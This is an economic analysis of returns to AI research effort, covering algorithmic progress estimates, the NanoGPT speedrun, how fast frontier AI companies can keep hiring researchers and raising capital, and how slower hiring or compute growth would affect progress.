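| Algorithmic progress | Effort grows 2.5x a year | Effort grows 3.2x a year | Effort grows 3.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3x a year | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10x a year | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 50x a year | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Most of the uncertainty about the return to research effort comes from uncertainty about the pace of algorithmic progress. The estimated return ranges from 0.6 to 3.4 across Epoch AI's 80% interval for that pace, which runs from 2x to 50x a year. Changing how people and compute are weighted affects the estimate much less.

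The estimate of 1 also uses pretraining progress from 2012 to 2023 but staff growth from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's total staff grew only about 1.4x a year before February 2023. If that rate was typical of the earlier period and experimental compute grew 3x a year, research effort grew about 2.3x a year and the return was 1.3 rather than 1.

Estimates of recent progress should include post-training, because many of the researchers counted work on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training multiplies the 3x a year from pretraining by a further 3x. The total is then 9x a year, which implies a return of 1.9 if effort grows 3.2x. This is close to the estimate based on 10x, but both rely on rough judgements of how much post-training contributes.

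The formula is exact only when progress is steady, which it may not have been. If progress is still catching up with the faster hiring since early 2023, dividing the growth rates gives too low a return. Leaving out research done by AI systems makes the estimate too high, because effort then appears to grow more slowly than it does. A return of about 2 fits recent figures better than 1, but neither can be ruled out.

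### Evidence from older software

Eth and Davidson asked whether AI progress would speed up if AI systems did all the research. In their model, it does when the return is above 1. They define the return as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Under steady growth, cumulative research grows at the same rate as current research, so their return equals the ratio above.

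Most of their estimates come from Epoch AI, where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho published a survey of methods for estimating such returns in 2024. For computer vision, the researchers compared gains in training efficiency from 2012 to 2022 with growth in the number of researchers in the field. They did similar work for four other kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.8 |
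| Linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson think computer vision is the most relevant of these five fields to frontier AI, but the 90% interval for its return runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the return could be above or below 1.

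They also tried a calculation for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7% a year, which gives a return of about 4. They rightly advise treating this estimate with particular caution. Close to half of the families hardly improved at all, so the median family was only just among those that did. If a few more families had not improved, the median improvement and the estimated return would both have been near zero.

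For present-day AI, Eth and Davidson put the return at 1 to 4. They start from the estimates above and raise them by up to 2x for gains that multiply with better training, such as post-training, and plausibly by another 2x for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't capture. Both adjustments are guesses. An estimate that starts from progress of 10x a year already includes post-training, so the first adjustment would count it twice.

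A bigger problem is that the computer vision estimate counts only researchers. A return of 1.4 and a doubling of efficiency every nine months imply that the number of researchers grew about 1.9x a year. The compute used to train notable AI models grew 4x to 5x a year over the same period. If experimental compute for vision grew 4.5x a year and had a weight of two thirds in research effort, then research effort grew about 3.4x a year and the return was closer to 0.8. This calculation is rough, but it shows that growth in compute could account for much of the apparent return to researchers.

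### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that comes unusually close to holding compute fixed. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the same number as the smallest version of GPT-2. When a contributor beats the record, the new code becomes the starting point for everyone else.

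METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the contest's first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that training time fell closely in line with the arithmetic required, so the contest mostly measures algorithmic efficiency rather than faster code.

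Much of the speedup came from other people's research. METR classified each idea by origin and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7x speedup. Techniques that contributors substantially adapted produced 3.0x, and ideas that originated in the contest produced 1.6x. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. That idea was Muon, an optimiser that companies have since used to train large models.

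In July 2026, METR estimated how much labour these gains took. Two prolific contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with reported hours, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. The corrected estimate for records since early 2025 was about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

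METR calls this estimate highly uncertain. The AI model's estimate for one record was 7 hours, while the contributor who set it remembered spending 40. The contributors' figures leave out general thinking time, which one of them put at about 500 hours over a year, spread across 18 records. They also leave out the time of people who tried for weeks and never set a record.

The cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR notes that this implies a β close to 0 over that range, because ideas did not get noticeably harder to find as training speed doubled. Taken literally, a β that low would make the return to research enormous. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the contest's earlier history supports this. Before the nineteenth record, a 1% gain cost only about $200, though mostly because contributors were copying techniques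 that others had paid to develop.

The same data can give a very low return. From the nineteenth record to April 2026, speed rose 2.3x while METR's running total of labour rose from about $50,000 to $250,000. Dividing the logarithm of the speed increase by the logarithm of the labour increase gives a return of 0.5 on Eth and Davidson's definition. But if the earlier research that contributors borrowed had cost $1 million, counting it would lower the growth in cumulative effort to 1.2x and raise the return to almost 5. Nobody knows what that research cost, so the speedrun can't determine the long-run return.

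### The dispute over optimisation records

Before METR estimated the hours, its researcher Thomas Kwa compared performance in the speedrun with the number of lines of code behind it. After 53 optimisations, improvements were getting smaller and taking more code, which he saw as a sign of steeply diminishing returns. He also argued that if large gains were easy to find, frontier companies could make 3x progress a year with small increases in labour or compute. In practice, they had been increasing compute about 5x a year and labour about 3x.

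The contributor to the AI Futures Model replied that a constant return produces a straight line only when both efficiency and cumulative effort are plotted on logarithmic scales. Kwa's charts used a logarithmic scale only for performance, if at all, so their curves could bend even if the return never changed. The contributor added that a bend might also appear because the contest was near a hard limit, compute had not stayed fixed, or lines of code were a poor measure of work.

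Kwa doubted that the contest had reached a limit, because two more improvements had arrived that week. The objection to measuring effort in lines of code is stronger. In METR's interviews, one contributor described a one-line change that took about five hours and brought a 1.3% gain, while the record that took 40 hours was also a fairly small patch. Most of the time went on failed ideas that left no code.

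Calendar time is no better as a measure of effort. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell 20% in three months. Extrapolating from the first half of the year would have wrongly suggested that the contest was almost over. Progress may have stalled because the remaining ideas were hard to find or because fewer people were looking.

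Kwa's point about the companies is harder to assess. Their large increases in inputs are what we would expect if progress needs ever more effort. But companies would also have expanded if each extra researcher and chip was profitable, whether or not progress would have slowed without them.

The contest shows that people can find large efficiency gains without more hardware. The two contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But the contest's costs don't apply to frontier companies. Progress of 3x a year is equivalent to about 110 successive gains of 1%, which at the speedrun's price would cost only $275,000. Frontier companies pay their researchers far more than that, and those researchers need methods that work on much larger models.

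### Telling cause from correlation

Dividing the rate of algorithmic progress by the growth rate of research staff gives an answer whether or not researchers caused the progress. Spending on office lunches has presumably grown about as fast as staff, so the same calculation would give a similar return for lunches. It is much more plausible that researchers caused the progress, but the growth rates alone can't show how much of it they caused.

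Growth in compute is the main rival explanation for algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Gundlach and colleagues that put pretraining progress at 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at frontier scale. If research effort grew 3x a year, the return on that effort is 0.4 for small models and 0.8 for the largest ones. The same researchers produced both gains, so part of the progress at the frontier depended on having more compute to use the new methods.

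Results for GPT-2 support the same conclusion. METR cites two analyses that found arithmetic savings of about 1.6x to 1.7x a year since 2019. The higher figure of 2.5x a year also includes gains from doing the same arithmetic faster on the same hardware.

Eth and Davidson accept that growing compute may have made discoveries easier, because each time companies could afford larger models, their researchers could look for methods that nobody had been able to try at that size. They therefore lower their range for the return from 1 to 4 down to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing. They still expect some progress, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The lower range seems more suitable for judging what researchers can do without more hardware, although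 the size of the reduction is a guess.

Success also leads companies to hire. OpenAI's headcount grew much faster after ChatGPT brought it customers and investors. If a company makes a discovery and then hires because of it, its headcount and efficiency will rise together even if the new people contribute little. Comparing companies doesn't remove the problem, since the most successful ones can hire the most people. Companies also learn from one another and from universities, so a company with few researchers can benefit from research done elsewhere.

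Better statistics can't fully solve this, because labour and compute at the frontier have both grown quickly and fairly smoothly, with almost no periods when one rose without the other. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that existing estimates rely on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward.

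Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. A company could double the researchers on some teams, the compute on others and both on a third group, and leave the rest unchanged. Because the teams would be chosen at random, differences in their progress could not be explained by successful teams being given more resources. If teams with only their researchers doubled made improvements 1.2 times as fast as unchanged teams, the elasticity of progress with respect to labour would be ln 1.2 divided by ln 2, or about 0.26.

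That figure would combine λ with labour's weight in research effort, but the company could learn little about β from it. To estimate β, the company would have to give the teams equal resources again and check whether those that had got ahead now made smaller percentage gains. It would also have to stop the teams from sharing discoveries in the meantime. Few companies would willingly keep a useful method from half their researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that even the simpler trial would be expensive.

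They propose two cheaper options. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people, though AI systems may help with different parts of the work than extra researchers would. It could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Managers know a lot about what is holding up their own projects, but they may misjudge how hard it will be to find new ideas once they have used up the current ones.

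Some outside events could also help, such as a change in visa rules that suddenly stopped one company from hiring abroad. Its research staff would then grow more slowly for reasons unrelated to its recent discoveries. If its compute kept growing as before, comparing its later progress with that of similar companies would give some evidence of the effect of labour.

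## How long hiring can keep growing

In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Heninger extended his growth rates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to July 2033, which he calls reckless. He then did the same for OpenAI and Anthropic using Epoch AI's headcounts from press reports. The table adds a third version that uses the 2026 counts of 4,500 people at OpenAI in March, growing 2.2x a year, and 5,300 at Anthropic in September, growing 2.7x a year.

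| Company and data | July 2027 | July 2030 | July 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Heninger's main data | 26,000 | 210,000 | 1.8 million |
| OpenAI, press counts to 2025 | 7,400 | 37,000 | 180,000 |
| OpenAI, 2026 count | 12,500 | 130,000 | 1.4 million |
| Anthropic, Heninger's main data | 11,000 | 160,000 | 2.4 million |
| Anthropic, press counts to 2025 | 14,000 | 360,000 | 9.4 million |
| Anthropic, 2026 count | 11,000 | 220,000 | 4.3 million |
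| Google DeepMind, Heninger's main data | 11,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |

Heninger thought a different method might change his projections by a factor of two. For OpenAI in 2033, projections from the two data sources differ by a factor of ten, because a small difference in the growth rate compounds over eight years.

If growth continues at the rates in Heninger's main data, the three companies would employ about 4.3 million people in 2033, two-thirds as many as the whole American technology industry employed when he wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic would each be about as large as Walmart (2.1 million employees) or Amazon (1.56 million). Heninger finds this large but not completely absurd. He expects shortages of people with particular skills, but no hard limit on hiring before 2033. By 2047 the same growth rates would give Anthropic 600 billion employees, so growth has to slow at some point between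 those years.

### How many researchers there are

Heninger's view is reasonable for total staff. Salespeople, accountants and support workers come from labour markets of millions of people, and a company can train most of them within months. Capabilities researchers need particular skills that far fewer people have.

In *GATE*, Epoch AI guesses that the world has about 50,000 AI researchers. It starts from a count of roughly 20,000 people who published machine learning papers in 2019 and allows for growth since then. The guess is crude because many people who publish papers couldn't do useful work at a frontier company, and many good engineers never publish.

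The three companies together probably had a little over 20,000 employees in September 2026, if OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept growing at their earlier rates. If 30% of those employees were capabilities researchers, which is also a guess, there were about 6,000 of them. The time until R researchers growing at a log rate g fill a pool of P people is:

years = ln(P / R) / g

A pool of 50,000 is 8.3 times a starting workforce of 6,000, so the workforce could double about three times. The table shows the result for other pool sizes.

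| Pool | At 2x a year | At 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (half of Epoch AI's guess) | 2.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 50,000 (all of it) | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 500,000 (with large-scale retraining) | 6.4 years | 10.9 years |
| 6.4 million (everyone in the American technology industry) | 10.1 years | 17.2 years |

The first row is more realistic than the second, because Meta, xAI, Chinese companies and universities also employ AI researchers and won't give them all up. Universities need some to teach the next generation. The last row is an extreme case, since it would require every programmer and accountant in the industry to become a researcher.

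Errors in these guesses have a limited effect on how long growth can last. If the starting number is 3,000 instead of 6,000, annual doubling lasts one more year. A pool ten times as large adds only 3.3 years. The growth rate matters more, and 2x a year is probably too high for the three companies together. Their total staff grew about 1.7x a year after 2023, and the number of researchers probably grew more slowly.

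The pool also grows. New researchers come from universities, but a doctorate usually takes four years or more, so most of the people who will finish one by 2030 have already started. If the pool gains 10,000 people a year, from doctoral programmes or elsewhere, companies that double their researchers every year would use up a pool that starts at 50,000 in 3.9 years instead of 3.1. At 1.5x a year, they would take 7.5 years instead of 5.2, so newcomers extend slower growth by much longer. Once the companies had hired everyone, they could add only the 10,000 newcomers each year. If they had doubled annually, they would have about 89,000 researchers by then, and their growth would fall to 1.1x a year.

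Immigration affects how much of the world's pool a company can reach, but not the size of the pool. If visa rules shut an American company out of half the pool, it loses one doubling, or one year of growth at 2x per year. It can recover some of that by opening offices abroad, if it is willing to split its research between countries and give staff outside headquarters access to its secrets and computing. Visa limits are therefore more serious for one company, or for one country's companies, than for the field.

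Retraining people from other fields could add far more people to AI research than universities can. Physicists and mathematicians already know much of the mathematics that AI research uses, and software engineers can build the tools for experiments. A pool of 500,000 would equal about one in 13 workers in the American technology industry, though many could come from other countries and fields. But coding skill transfers more quickly than research taste, so retraining would give AI companies many capable research engineers long before it gave them many people who could decide what to test.

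If the number of researchers doubles each year, Heninger's view requires the three companies to have about 650,000 of them by July 2033, which is 13 times Epoch AI's guess for the whole world. This isn't impossible, but it would take retraining people on a scale the companies have so far had no reason to try. At 1.5x a year, they would need about 93,000, which is more plausible.

### Training and managing the newcomers

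Even when there are plenty of candidates, existing staff have to interview them and teach the new hires how the company works. When a research staff grows by a factor of G in a year, each existing researcher has to absorb an average of G − 1 newcomers. That is 0.4 newcomers each at 1.4x a year, and 1.7 at 2.7x.

If each newcomer takes up a tenth of an existing researcher's time in the first year, training would take up 17% of existing researchers' time at a company growing 2.7x a year, compared with 4% at 1.4x. If each hire also takes 100 hours of researchers' time for interviews and reading applications, growing 2.7x would take another 170 hours per existing researcher, or roughly a tenth of the working year. Together, hiring and training would take up about a quarter of existing researchers' time.

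That is a large loss, but the proportion lost stays the same every year as long as the company grows at the same rate. It reduces research output without stopping the company from growing. Anthropic's total staff grew 2.7x a year for 21 months, so this pace is manageable up to a few thousand people. Nobody has tried it with tens of thousands of researchers.

The number of management layers grows slowly. If every manager supervises eight people, a company needs only one more layer each time it grows eightfold. Finding good managers is harder. In a company that doubles every year, at least half of the managers have been in the job for less than a year, and many of them will have joined as researchers not long before they were promoted. Their mistakes are expensive when each team controls a lot of computing power.

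Secrecy also gets harder as staff numbers grow, because a method that 5,000 people know is harder to protect than one that 50 know. A company can divide its research into closed teams, but the teams then duplicate more work. Difficulties like these probably lead companies to slow hiring before they reach any absolute limit.

### Why the next researcher costs more than the last

When researchers are scarce, a company can't get twice as many by doubling its budget. It has to offer more to attract people from other jobs, and then its existing staff expect similar pay. With the elasticity of 0.35 from *GATE*, the relation between research spending and research labour is:

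labour = constant × spending^0.35

Under the formula, a 1% increase in staff requires about 2.9% more spending (1 divided by 0.35). Since spending is the number of researchers times their average pay, average pay has to rise about 1.9%.

Suppose a company employs 100 researchers at $1 million each, and to hire one more it has to raise everyone's pay to about $1.019 million. Its total pay bill rises from $100 million to about $102.9 million. The new researcher therefore costs the company about $2.9 million, of which $1.9 million is the pay rise for the other 100.

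| Elasticity | Spending needed to double labour | Spending needed for three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16x | 4,096x |
| 0.35 | 7.2x | 380x |
| 1 | 2x | 8x |

Epoch AI considers low, central and high values for the elasticity of research labour to spending. At the central value of 0.35, doubling research labour every year for three years would multiply the pay bill by 380, which no company could afford for long. To model software progress, Epoch AI multiplies 0.35 by its parallelisation exponent of 0.4, giving 0.14, so doubling research spending makes progress only about 10% faster at first.

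Epoch AI also uses the figure of 0.35 for research on chips, so it is not specific to frontier AI. Its estimate of the initial wage bill, $5 billion a year worldwide for 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, is also too low for frontier AI companies. OpenAI's stock awards alone came to about $6 billion for roughly 4,000 employees.

Anthropic's accounts suggest a somewhat higher elasticity. Its share-based pay rose 7.7x between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its staff grew about 2.7x. If total pay rose as fast as share-based pay, the elasticity was about 0.5. But the value of share awards also depends on the company's share price, and these figures cover all employees, not just researchers. A company can also hire from its rivals, but the field as a whole can't, so the field's elasticity should be lower than a successful recruiter's.

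The elasticity should also be higher over ten years than over one. In the summer of 2025, Meta could only bid for people who were already researchers. A student who chose a degree that summer because of those offers may be ready to work by 2030. Slow growth therefore costs less per researcher than fast growth, even if both end with the same number of people.

### The 2025 warning about capital

Heninger was more worried about a shortage of money than a shortage of people. In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, he estimated that OpenAI had received about $62 billion from investors by September 2025, and that this total was growing 2.2x a year. Anthropic had received about $30 billion, growing 3.5x a year, and xAI about $22 billion, growing 3.3x. If those rates continued, the three companies would have received $780 billion by July 2027, more than 60% of the $1.2 trillion that American venture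 capital funds then managed. He concluded that they could run out of American venture capital in mid-2027.

In his later projections, the three would have received about $23 trillion by July 2030, well above the $14.3 trillion in all sovereign wealth funds. By July 2033 they would have received more than the world's total wealth of about $500 trillion. The money would have to come from new wealth that AI created.

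So far, the companies have raised money faster than Heninger's trend. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to its prospectus as quoted by thezvi, compared with about $84 billion on the trend. It was due to receive about $79.4 billion more from its public share sale in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That would bring its total to roughly $220 billion, four-fifths of what Heninger's trend gave for July 2027. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, nearly twice what he estimated it had received in its whole history.

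The supply of American venture capital did not limit the companies, because they found money elsewhere. Heninger had already noted that they were borrowing and taking investments from sovereign wealth funds. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that Anthropic's share sale drew orders for nearly seven times the shares available. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $10 billion in the sale. Google DeepMind doesn't depend on outside investors, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, can fund it from its other businesses.

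A bigger problem is that the warning assumes the companies spend most of the capital they receive. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic still had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, so its net use of investors' money since its founding was only about $9.4 billion. Much of that money was new, though, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts its cash and short-term investments six months earlier at $20.28 billion.

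The company needed so little because its revenue grew much faster than it had expected. In 2025, Anthropic projected 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its "base case" and $34.5 billion in its best case. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, almost the best case for all of 2027. The company also made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026.

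OpenAI fits Heninger's assumption better. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that the company will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, up from $8 billion in 2025. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic.

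OpenAI's longer forecasts come from an investor presentation that the Financial Times saw in September. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) puts revenue at $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, and total cash burn at $278 billion over the five years. If that total still holds, the later forecasts for 2026 and 2027 leave $193 billion of cash burn for 2028–2030, or about $64 billion a year. OpenAI had a little over $100 billion in reserve at the end of September 2026, so it would run out of money during 2028 unless it raised more.

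OpenAI has recently had difficulty raising more money. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had found only about $15 billion. Investors were competing to buy Anthropic's shares at about the same time, which suggests they were still willing to fund AI companies but had become more selective.

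Heninger's warning was therefore wrong about Anthropic and about venture capital as a limit. It may still be right about OpenAI, though a year or so later than mid-2027. He is also right more generally that capital growing 2x or 3x a year must eventually exceed what investors have, and that only revenue can replace it as the source of funding.

### Pay, compute and what a squeeze would cut

Revenue also has to cover the computing power that companies have already agreed to buy. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030. thezvi puts the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years. The totals probably differ because they cover different kinds of contract and different versions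 of the filing.

Half of $900.9 billion over a little more than four years is about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualized, so it would have to rise to about 1.6 times that level to cover the commitments alone. At the third quarter's growth of 45%, that would take about four months. If growth stopped, the commitments would exhaust the company's cash within a few years.

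AI companies spend much less on pay than on compute. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost $2 million each in cash and shares, the total is $10.6 billion a year, a tenth of the average compute commitment. OpenAI expects to spend $856 billion on compute by the end of 2030 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, $262 billion on everything else. Pay is only part of that second figure, which is 23% of the total.

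If hiring stayed fast and OpenAI's staff grew 2.2x a year until 2030, the company would have to pay for about 236,000 years of work between 2026 and 2030. At $500,000 a year in cash per employee, this would cost $118 billion, which fits within the $262 billion. At $1.1 million, pay would use up the whole amount, leaving nothing for marketing or offices. Scarcity could easily raise pay that much.

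Paying employees in shares saves cash but dilutes existing shareholders, which also limits hiring. In 2026, an average award of $1.5 million for 4,500 employees would have cost shareholders about 0.8% of a company worth $852 billion. With 131,000 employees in 2030, the same average award would total $197 billion a year, or 16% of a company worth $1.2 trillion. Shareholders would be unlikely to accept that unless the company's value grew almost as fast as its staff.

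An older projection, in a comment under Heninger's post, covers research pay specifically. It estimates OpenAI's 2030 research budget from figures The Information published in September 2025. The estimate includes about $40 billion for research costs other than compute, apparently mostly pay, which would fund 20,000 researchers at $2 million per researcher. If OpenAI had about 1,350 researchers in March 2026, or 30% of its staff, their number could grow 1.9x a year until mid-2030. At $4 million per researcher, it could grow only 1.6x a year. OpenAI has raised its spending plans since then, so the actual budget may be larger.

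If funding became tight, new hiring would probably slow first. A company can stop recruiting within a week, but it can't easily get out of its compute contracts. Most of Anthropic's cloud agreements are noncancelable, and it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". But if Anthropic's staff would otherwise have grown 2.7x in a year, a hiring freeze would save only about $9 billion that year, at $2 million per employee, which is less than a tenth of the compute commitments.

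A longer squeeze would therefore have to reduce compute as well. Companies would first cut chip orders they had planned but not yet placed. These plans can change quickly. OpenAI's compute target rose from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), and it could presumably fall as quickly. A company could also rent out chips or move them from experiments to paying customers, which would bring in money without breaking any contract but leave researchers with less compute.

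Existing capabilities researchers would probably be among the last employees laid off. If a company has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, dismissing the people who know how to use them saves little money and wastes much of the chips' value. Some researchers might leave anyway, because a fall in the share price reduces the value of their stock awards.

### The case for growth into the 2030s

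Hiring can continue for many years if it slows. From 6,000 researchers in September 2026, growth of 1.3x a year leads to about 35,000 in July 2033, which is fewer than Epoch AI's guess for the number of AI researchers worldwide today. The companies would still need to hire many researchers away from universities and competitors, but the field would have seven years to train more.

Money also looks like less of a constraint on hiring than it did in 2025. Anthropic had about 4,100 employees at the end of June 2026, so its cash and short-term investments came to roughly $32 million per employee. It needs much of that for compute, but it could clearly have afforded to hire faster. OpenAI now expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from its 2025 forecasts of $55 billion to $60 billion for that year. If AI products keep improving, revenue could continue to rise faster than pay.

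OpenAI can also still sell shares to the public. Michael Field, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, said public equity is the cheapest source of money for these companies, according to Boston 25 News. A listing in 2027 would come before OpenAI's current cash runs out.

### The case for a slowdown within a few years

The fastest-growing companies can't keep growing at this rate without an enormous increase in the number of researchers. If the three companies can hire half of today's pool and half of each year's 10,000 newcomers, their staff could double annually for only 2.7 years, until mid-2029. Pay would rise well before then. With a labour supply elasticity of 0.35, it would more than triple each time staff doubled.

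Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Revenue therefore grew 2.5x from the first quarter to the second. It grew only 1.45x from the second to the third, though that pace is still equivalent to 4.4x a year. One company's difficult quarter is also weak evidence, especially since Anthropic had trouble with the quality of its models.

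Demand may also be limited. According to another comment under Heninger's post, written in 2025, one company could earn at most about $100 billion a year from AI assistants unless the assistants became much more capable. This estimate is based on 5 million professionals each paying $20,000 a year. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is slightly higher. If revenue falls short of the forecast, OpenAI will have to raise still more money or cut spending, which is easiest to do by hiring less.

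A company may also choose to hire less because it doesn't need more people. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. This is little evidence about researchers, whose work brings in revenue only indirectly, but it weakens the assumption that a larger company must have proportionally more employees.

The number of capabilities researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined could hardly keep doubling every year beyond 2030 without mass retraining. Growth of 1.5x a year, which is closer to their recent combined pace, could last until early 2032 on the same assumptions about the pool of candidates. It would probably slow gradually as candidates became more expensive. A shortage of researchers is likely to slow hiring at Anthropic and Google DeepMind before a shortage of money does, but OpenAI could run short of money first.

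### Calls to pace AI development

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up with AI capabilities. Moran quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. After Anthropic's listing, he also promised that the company "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as it needs to be confident that they are safe. thezvi reads the prospectus as much less demanding than this promise. It commits Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators, but thezvi takes it to mean that the company will not slow down further unless the rest of the industry does.

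A company that delays a large training run can still recruit people to prepare the next one, but some of its researchers may move to other work within the company. Amodei said that Anthropic would need to put more of its talent into checking that its systems are safe and secure. Suppose a company would have doubled its capabilities researchers in a year, but a fifth of the enlarged group moves to safety work. The number of capabilities researchers then grows only 1.6x, even though the company hired just as many people.

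By OpenAI's own account, pacing has already affected its finances. Altman said in September that the company would not list its shares in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Tom's Hardware reports that some experts suspect it was also worried about how public investors would value such large losses. The delay has kept OpenAI from raising money on the stock market while private investors are hesitating.

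An industry-wide agreement could have a larger effect if it froze research hiring, which Amodei has not proposed. Universities would keep producing researchers during the freeze. If the three companies stayed at 6,000 researchers for two years and then doubled that number every year, they would use up the growing pool of 50,000 after 6.2 years, at the end of 2032, instead of after 3.9 years, in the summer of 2030.

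## What slower hiring or spending would do to algorithmic progress

In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Heninger asked how long AI companies could keep growing, but did not predict what would happen if they ran short of capital. Progress might settle into a slower exponential trend, or there might be an "AI winter", when funding and progress both dry up. The Jones model gives a rough answer. The calculations below assume that AI systems add nothing to research, so they describe the pace that people can sustain with the experimental compute they have.

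If hiring or spending slows, the long-run rate of algorithmic progress depends on how heavily labour and compute count in research effort, and how soon progress slows to that rate depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A company could hardly notice the change for a year or two, even if it loses much of its long-run growth.

### Where progress settles

Suppose again that labour grows 2.3x a year, experimental compute grows 3.7x, and labour has a weight of one third. Research effort then grows at a log rate of 1.15, of which labour contributes 0.28 and compute 0.87. If companies stop expanding their research staff and only replace people who leave, effort grows at 0.87, which is 24% slower. The long-run log growth rate of algorithmic progress is the return to research times the growth rate of effort, so it also falls by 24%, whatever the return is. Progress of 3x a year would slow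 to 2.3x, and 10x would slow to 5.7x.

With the labour weight of 0.8 from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, the same growth in people and compute gives:

growth in effort = 0.8 × ln 2.3 + 0.2 × ln 3.7 = 0.67 + 0.26 = 0.93

Stopping hiring now would cut long-run growth by 72%, to 0.26, and slow progress from 3x a year to 1.4x. But a labour weight of one third suits frontier companies better, so a fall of 24% is more plausible. Even that may be too high, because the 2.3x is growth in total staff. If capabilities researchers grew only 1.8x a year, a hiring stop would reduce long-run growth by 18%.

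The table compares slower hiring with slower compute growth, starting from algorithmic progress of 3x a year. "Halves" means the log growth rate halves, so labour grows 1.5x a year instead of 2.3x, and compute grows 1.9x instead of 3.7x.

| Case | Growth halves, labour weight ⅓ | Growth halves, labour weight 0.8 | Growth stops, labour weight ⅓ | Growth stops, labour weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
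| Hiring slows alone | 2.6x | 2.0x | 2.3x | 1.4x |
| Compute slows alone | 2.0x | 2.6x | 1.3x | 2.2x |
| Both slow together | 1.7x | 1.7x | 1x (no growth) | 1x (no growth) |

If labour has a weight of one third, stopping compute growth would slow progress far more than stopping hiring, because compute has twice the weight and has been growing faster. If both inputs slow in the same proportion, the weights don't matter. Halving both growth rates would halve the log rate of progress and reduce the annual factor to its square root, so progress of 10x a year would become 3.2x.

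A shortage of qualified researchers would slow hiring alone, while a lasting shortage of money would slow both.

A freeze on spending would slow algorithmic progress less than the bottom row suggests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing performance a dollar buys rises about 1.3x a year. A company with a fixed compute budget and a fixed research staff could therefore increase its research effort slowly, and algorithmic progress would fall from 3x a year and settle at about 1.2x instead of fading away.

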